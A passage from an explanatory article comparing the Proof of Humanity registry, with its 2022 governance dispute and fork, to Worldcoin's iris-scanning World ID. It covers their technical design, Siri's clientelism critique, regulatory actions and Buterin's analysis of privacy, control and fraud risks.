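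The dispute became personal. Critics tried to remove Lesaege from the Mission Board for exceeding his powers, and one of his defenders accused Siri of overreach for calling a board vote to change how the DAO counted votes. The two sides also argued over credit. Siri called the registry a joint venture, while a Kleros supporter said none of the developers regarded him as a founder. TIME corrected its article to describe Siri as a board member. Some members begged the two sides to reconcile in a thread Lesaege started, *Making sense of recent drama in Proof of Humanity*, and others told them to stop wasting time and split.

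In September 2022, *A Peaceful Fork* (clesaege.eth, santi.eth and Andrei, 2022) set out terms for splitting Proof of Humanity in two. Both branches would recognise the people already on the registry, and each would take half the treasury. Kleros' branch would run on the Ethereum and Gnosis blockchains, and the branch aligned with UBI would run on Polygon. Before the split, each branch needed members to approve its constitution. Siri said that about 80 percent of the proposal's text was his but that he had never agreed to the constitutional vote, and he called the proposal fraudulent. The reply was that he had agreed to the vote in conversation and had then blocked the person trying to settle the wording. The members decided to fork in November 2022.

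Cossar and colleagues concluded that weak democratic procedures had deepened the divisions. Their group, BlockchainGov, disclosed that one researcher had worked with Democracy Earth and another belonged to Kleros' research team, so the study had ties to both sides. A BlockchainGov member who summarised the findings highlighted the lack of a neutral arbitrator for disputes involving Kleros, and public ballots that discouraged people from voting against their own faction. MEDLab also blames competing Telegram groups, whose administrators the members couldn't agree on, and says the token's early loss of value added to the tension.

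The registry had no central owner, but jurors, developers and chat administrators all had some power over it, and members had no agreed way to settle disputes between them. Members did have the right to leave with the membership list and half the money, a protection that a company's customers rarely get. But the original developers stayed with Kleros, and by April 2026 only the Kleros branch seemed to be active, according to MEDLab.

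In July 2023 the plan for that branch, *The way forward for Proof Of Humanity (Origin)*, described the UBI token as apparently abandoned by its founder, though this was the other side's view of Siri's project. It proposed cheaper registration, closer analysis of who vouches for whom, and live video interviews for suspicious applicants. It also suggested making applicants swear that they controlled their own wallet, but Kleros' tutorial still gives the original sentence.

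The project's website, *Unlocking New Possibilities*, calls the system "AI-resistant". Kleros is more careful in its FAQ, where it says members would have to require other evidence if software could no longer detect fake videos. There doesn't seem to be a published count of the registry's members for 2026.

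## World ID and Siri's objections to it

World ID grew out of almost the same worries as Siri's registry. Altman's project, which shortened its name from Worldcoin to World in October 2024, expected AI to fill the internet with convincing bots and take many people's jobs. Like the registry, it gave its members a new cryptocurrency. But while Proof of Humanity asked people to judge each other's videos, World built a machine to do the checking, a white sphere called the Orb that photographs a person's irises.

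Tiago Sada, the head of product at Tools for Humanity, explained this choice in an early 2024 interview with CriptoNoticias. He said that AI could easily solve CAPTCHAs and that checking email addresses didn't work. The team had considered passports and phones, but people forge documents, which also reveal a name and date of birth, and many people have no documents. Sada thought that more than half the world had no ID. That seems much too high, since Siddarth and colleagues counted 1.1 billion people who had trouble with official identification, or about one in seven of the world's population.

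Worldcoin's 2023 white paper also argued against relying on vouching, partly because AI would get better at faking the video calls that vouching networks use. That left biometrics, which must be very precise to work for everyone. To wrongly reject only 1 percent of newcomers once a billion people have enrolled, a system needs a false-match chance of about one in 100 billion per comparison. The company judged that irises, unlike faces, vary enough to make this possible.

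### From the Orb to a World ID

A user installs an app, which creates a private key and a matching public key, and then visits an Orb. The user shows the Orb a code containing the public key and looks into its camera. A human operator is also present, according to Cryptography Engineering (2023). The Orb photographs the iris and face and checks that the user is a living person. It then converts the iris image into an iris code, a string of 12,800 ones and zeros, which the phone app stores, according to Fortune (2026).

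Next, the system compares the new code with all the earlier ones. Two scans of the same eye give slightly different codes, while the codes of two different eyes differ in about half their digits, as two series of coin tosses would. The system can set a limit between the two. If the limit were a third of the digits, the system would treat a newcomer whose code differed from an existing one in 3,000 places as already enrolled, and would accept someone whose code differed from every existing one in about 6,400.

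The system then adds the newcomer's public key to a Merkle tree, as Alex Blania, the head of Tools for Humanity, explained in Blockworks' *Proving ‘Humanness’ Is No Easy Task on the Internet*. A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash represents the whole list. A phone needs only about 25 hashes to show that its key is among 18 million. It does this inside a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't reveal to a website which entry is the visitor's.

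World ID has to keep some data to recognise someone who comes back for a second ID. According to Buterin's *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), the iris codes were going to a central server in July 2023. Sada told CriptoNoticias that there was nothing to hack, because the Orb deletes its data immediately after processing. Blania similarly told Blockworks, "We don't have a database of biometric data or anything," which is true only if an iris code doesn't count as biometric data.

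World has since changed how it stores the codes. In *Exploring Proof of Personhood*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, Bloemen (2024) presented multi-party computation as one way to protect privacy. This method splits each digit into random-looking pieces that are held separately. For example, a 1 might be stored as two different digits and a 0 as two equal ones. Neither holder can read the code alone, but together they can calculate how many digits of two codes differ. World says separate organisations hold the pieces, including the blockchain company Nethermind and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. This is much safer than using one server, though enough of the holders could still reconstruct the codes if they colluded.

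About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In July the World Foundation reported more than 18 million verified people and more than 475 million proofs used, or about 26 each (PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*). Those 18 million are about 900 times as many people as Proof of Humanity ever reported, but less than 2 percent of the billion the company had planned to verify, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). Sada had put the number at 3.5 million in early 2024, so growth since then has averaged about half a million people a month. At that rate, reaching a billion would take more than 160 years.

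The app is now available in over 150 countries, but downloads are a poor measure of enrolment. Without an Orb scan, people can use it for a quick phone check or to prove their age or nationality from government documents, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Only the "Proof of Human" credential requires a scan.

### Siri's interview with Mario Pergolini

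Siri criticised Worldcoin in an interview with the Argentine broadcaster Mario Pergolini. CriptoNoticias reported on the interview a few days after President Javier Milei met Blania in California, so it probably took place in late May or early June 2024.

Siri said the criticism made of Worldcoin is that its makers were guilty of being "cyber-Peronists". He called the scheme "clientelismo puro", or pure clientelism, because it gives people money for something as precious as their identity and their iris. Clientelism is the trading of money or favours for political support. Opponents of Peronism, the movement founded by Juan Domingo Perón, have long accused it of doing this with poor voters. Siri presented the charge as other people's, but he explained the reason for it himself and didn't distance himself from it. The journalist who reported his remarks, not Siri, equated giving up biometric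 data with giving up a basic constitutional right.

Siri added that Worldcoin had a serious reputation problem around the world and that its advertising in Argentina had targeted both adults and minors. Sada had already told CriptoNoticias that the project doesn't admit minors. He said there were signs at the Orbs and operators who ask about age, and compared the checks to those in a bar, but conceded that somebody could lie.

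Siri's other objection was that registering people's irises had aroused a lot of suspicion because Argentina has had dictatorships and governments of very different ideologies. He called the information "extremely sensitive". CriptoNoticias connects this to the country's tradition of identifying the 30,000 people who disappeared after the 1976 coup, but that connection appears only in the reporter's paraphrase. It also doesn't clearly support his objection, because Argentina's national bank of genetic data, which also holds bodily data, has helped families find children whom the dictatorship took.

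In TIME in 2022, Siri had already objected to iris scanning, and he doesn't seem to have made any public statement in Worldcoin's favour.

By the time of the interview, more than 500,000 Argentines had accepted a scan in exchange for 25 of the project's tokens, worth about $120, or close to half the monthly minimum wage at the official exchange rate. "I did it because I don't have any money, for no other reason," a 64-year-old said in a report carried by Khaleej Times. In October 2024 the project had 2.2 million users in Argentina, according to La Nación's *“Soy muy fan del gobierno argentino”, dice el hombre detrás de Worldcoin* (2024), though some of them may only have had the app.

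Argentina's data agency, the AAIP, was investigating the project when Siri spoke, and CriptoNoticias reported that the project could be fined up to a billion pesos, or almost $1.1 million. The agency doesn't seem to have announced an outcome. The province of Buenos Aires separately fined the project about 194 million pesos in 2024 over unfair contract terms.

### Regulators elsewhere

Spain and Portugal temporarily stopped the scans in March 2024. Regulators in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea have also investigated the project, and some fined it or demanded that it delete data, according to IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals. Brazil's decision is closest to Siri's complaint. In January 2025, the country's data authority ordered the company to stop paying for scans because the money could keep people from consenting freely. Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of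 data collected there a few months later.

Colombia went furthest. Its data authority ordered a permanent shutdown in October 2025, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation and Tools for Humanity’s Biometric Data Operations*. Moss (2026) reported in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation* that the order had become final by July 2026.

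Altman told the IAPP's 2025 conference that people need time to become comfortable with new technology. Sada made a similar point in October 2026, using Apple's Touch ID as a comparison. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the unease, but Touch ID doesn't check a fingerprint against everyone else's.

### What each system reveals

Buterin compared World ID directly with Proof of Humanity in his 2023 essay, and he didn't think either was best at everything. His ratings are judgements rather than measurements:

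| Method | Resists fake people | Protects privacy | Stays decentralized | Easy to join and expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching networks | Very well, if run properly | Poorly | Fairly well | Not very |
| Ordinary cameras, as in Proof of Humanity | Poorly | Not very well | Fairly well | Very |
| Special hardware, as in World ID | Moderately | Fairly well | Not very well | Moderately |

On privacy, the comparison weakens Siri's case, because Proof of Humanity makes every member's face public. With World ID, somebody who scanned a person's iris and had access to World's codes could find out whether that person had enrolled, and the code might also reveal sex, ethnicity or a medical condition. Buterin thought this leak was small compared with what street cameras collect. Sada said there was no risk at all, because anybody could take your iris from an Instagram photo. If that were true, Buterin's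 concern would be more serious, because somebody with access to the codes could find out who had enrolled without a scan.

Siri's point about dictatorships applies even more strongly to his own registry. Police with footage of a demonstration could compare it with Proof of Humanity's videos without special equipment or anyone's permission, and find a wallet address next to each matching face. Public videos do let anyone audit the list, as he said in their defence, but that doesn't make them less useful to a hostile government.

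World's privacy advantage could shrink as it finds new uses for the scan. Zoom is adding a badge for people verified with World ID to signal that they are human and that they are who they claim to be (Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). A bank may want that on a sensitive call, but it goes beyond proof of personhood, which is supposed to leave out who someone is.

### Who controls admission

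Siri has the stronger case on control. Worldcoin set up a non-profit foundation as its steward in 2022, but Tools for Humanity, a venture-funded company chaired by Altman, continued to develop the project, according to Fortune (2023). The company's Orbs cost thousands of dollars each, and it was their only maker when Buterin wrote.

Buterin's main worry was that the Orb could have a hidden backdoor, which would let whoever controlled it create any number of fake people, even if the rest of the system were perfectly decentralized. "Everything is open source and auditable," Sada said in Nusca's newsletter. In 2023 most of the Orb's source code was public, though under a licence that Buterin didn't consider fully open source. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a particular Orb follows it.

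The project planned to let other manufacturers make Orbs and to inspect the devices, a process Buterin compared to nuclear inspections. More manufacturers would weaken the company's control, but a single dishonest one could then issue unlimited IDs. He suggested recording which Orb had produced each ID, so that others could cancel the IDs from a bad Orb. In July 2026 the World Foundation still described an open, decentralized protocol as a goal.

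Proof of Humanity needs no special hardware, and outsiders can inspect every entry. Its control problems came from the court and from the fights that ended in the 2022 fork. The advantage of open inspection also depends on people being able to recognise a fake face. As AI video improves, watching 5,000 videos will reveal less and less about whether the people in them exist.

### Whether payment undermines consent

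World answers the charge of clientelism by saying that it doesn't buy scans. Blania said in October 2024 that the tokens "are not a compensation" but an automatic payment to all members of the network. The UBI token fits that description equally well, and Siri had called it an important incentive to join. In September 2021 he said the challenge was to make UBI valuable and keep it that way (CriptoNoticias (2021)). If UBI had paid the $200 to $300 a month he hoped for, it would soon have given people a larger incentive to publish their faces than Worldcoin offered for scanning their irises.

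Proof of Humanity and World still differ in what they offer people who need money. In January 2022 the deposit for Proof of Humanity was worth about eight months of UBI payments, so the registry was useless to somebody who needed cash that day. World asked for no money and paid straight away, which puts more pressure on poor people to join but also excludes fewer of them. The offer has varied with the token's price, and Time's *The Orb Will See You Now* gives it as about $42.

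Political patrons also get something in return, and the people who paid for World's scans stood to profit from a larger membership. Sada said that more than 75 percent of World's tokens were for the public and about 25 percent for the team and investors, and that websites would pay the network for verifications.

Siri's criticism leaves out a benefit that Buterin saw in paying members. If members can register again and cancel their old ID, the payments give someone who has sold an ID a reason to take it back. But that works only if the seller understands the system and can reach an Orb.

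### AI fakes and hired people

Buterin expected the Orb to resist fakes better than a video registry, because a machine that examines someone in person can check many more features. He thought 3D-printed eyes or faces might eventually fool it. In July 2023, he predicted that checks using ordinary cameras might last only another one or two years. That was a good forecast, at least for short silent clips, since viewers in 2026 caught few of the fakes made with one open-source model. At three minutes a clip, a forger could make 5,000 fakes in about ten days on one graphics processor, though each application would also need a deposit and a vouch.

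Neither project was seeing many deepfake attacks when Buterin asked them, because attackers could cheaply and easily hire poor people to sign up instead. He gave $30 as an example of a price that would persuade someone to scan their eyes for a stranger's account. At that price, 5,000 World IDs would cost $150,000, or 300 times as much as text-message verification for as many ordinary accounts. The Orb makes a large attack expensive, but a government or rich company could still afford one.

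Registering again doesn't stop people from renting out their IDs either. For voting, Buterin considered a system that lets people secretly replace a vote they have sold, so a buyer can't be sure of getting anything. This fails if the buyer controlled the key from the start. He therefore suggested having four randomly chosen local people help with each registration, which would bring back some of the human checking that Siri favoured.

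In October 2026 World discussed letting its members delegate their proofs to AI agents, so that websites could limit how many requests or purchases each person's agents make. Bots with a verified owner would be accepted under this plan, which differs greatly from Siri's "frontier between ourselves and internet AI".

### Several issuers instead of one

In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed letting people get proof of personhood from issuers of their choice, such as governments, companies or non-profits. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential. The holder would have a different pseudonym on each website, and nobody could link the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the websites worked together. Several of the paper's many co-authors worked at OpenAI, which Altman also runs. Divya Siddarth, who had led the 2020 review that Siri co-signed,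 was also a co-author.

Having several issuers limits each one's power, but it also weakens the rule of one account per person. If a website accepted ten issuers, one person could open ten accounts. That is far fewer than 5,000, but in a vote split 510 to 490, three cheats on the losing side could reverse the result. People with access to only one issuer would have a tenth as many votes as someone with access to all ten.

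Buterin came to see some of this looseness as a benefit. He warned of privacy risks in systems that allow one ID per person, even when they use zero-knowledge proofs, according to a headline on Biometric Update's *Vitalik Buterin* page. In the 2025 essay behind the headline, he argued that strict uniqueness would stop people from keeping separate accounts for different parts of their lives, and that a government could force someone to reveal the secret linking all their activity. He preferred to have several ID issuers, none of which had nearly everyone as a member.

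Siri's 2023 essay had suggested combining biometrics with vouching. A vouching network that starts with a few hundred friends of its founders will miss large parts of the world, but he thought one that started with tens of millions of biometric IDs could work. World, with 18 million, is getting close to that size. The vouching network could then take over more of the checking as it improved, though its first members would all have been verified by the Orb.
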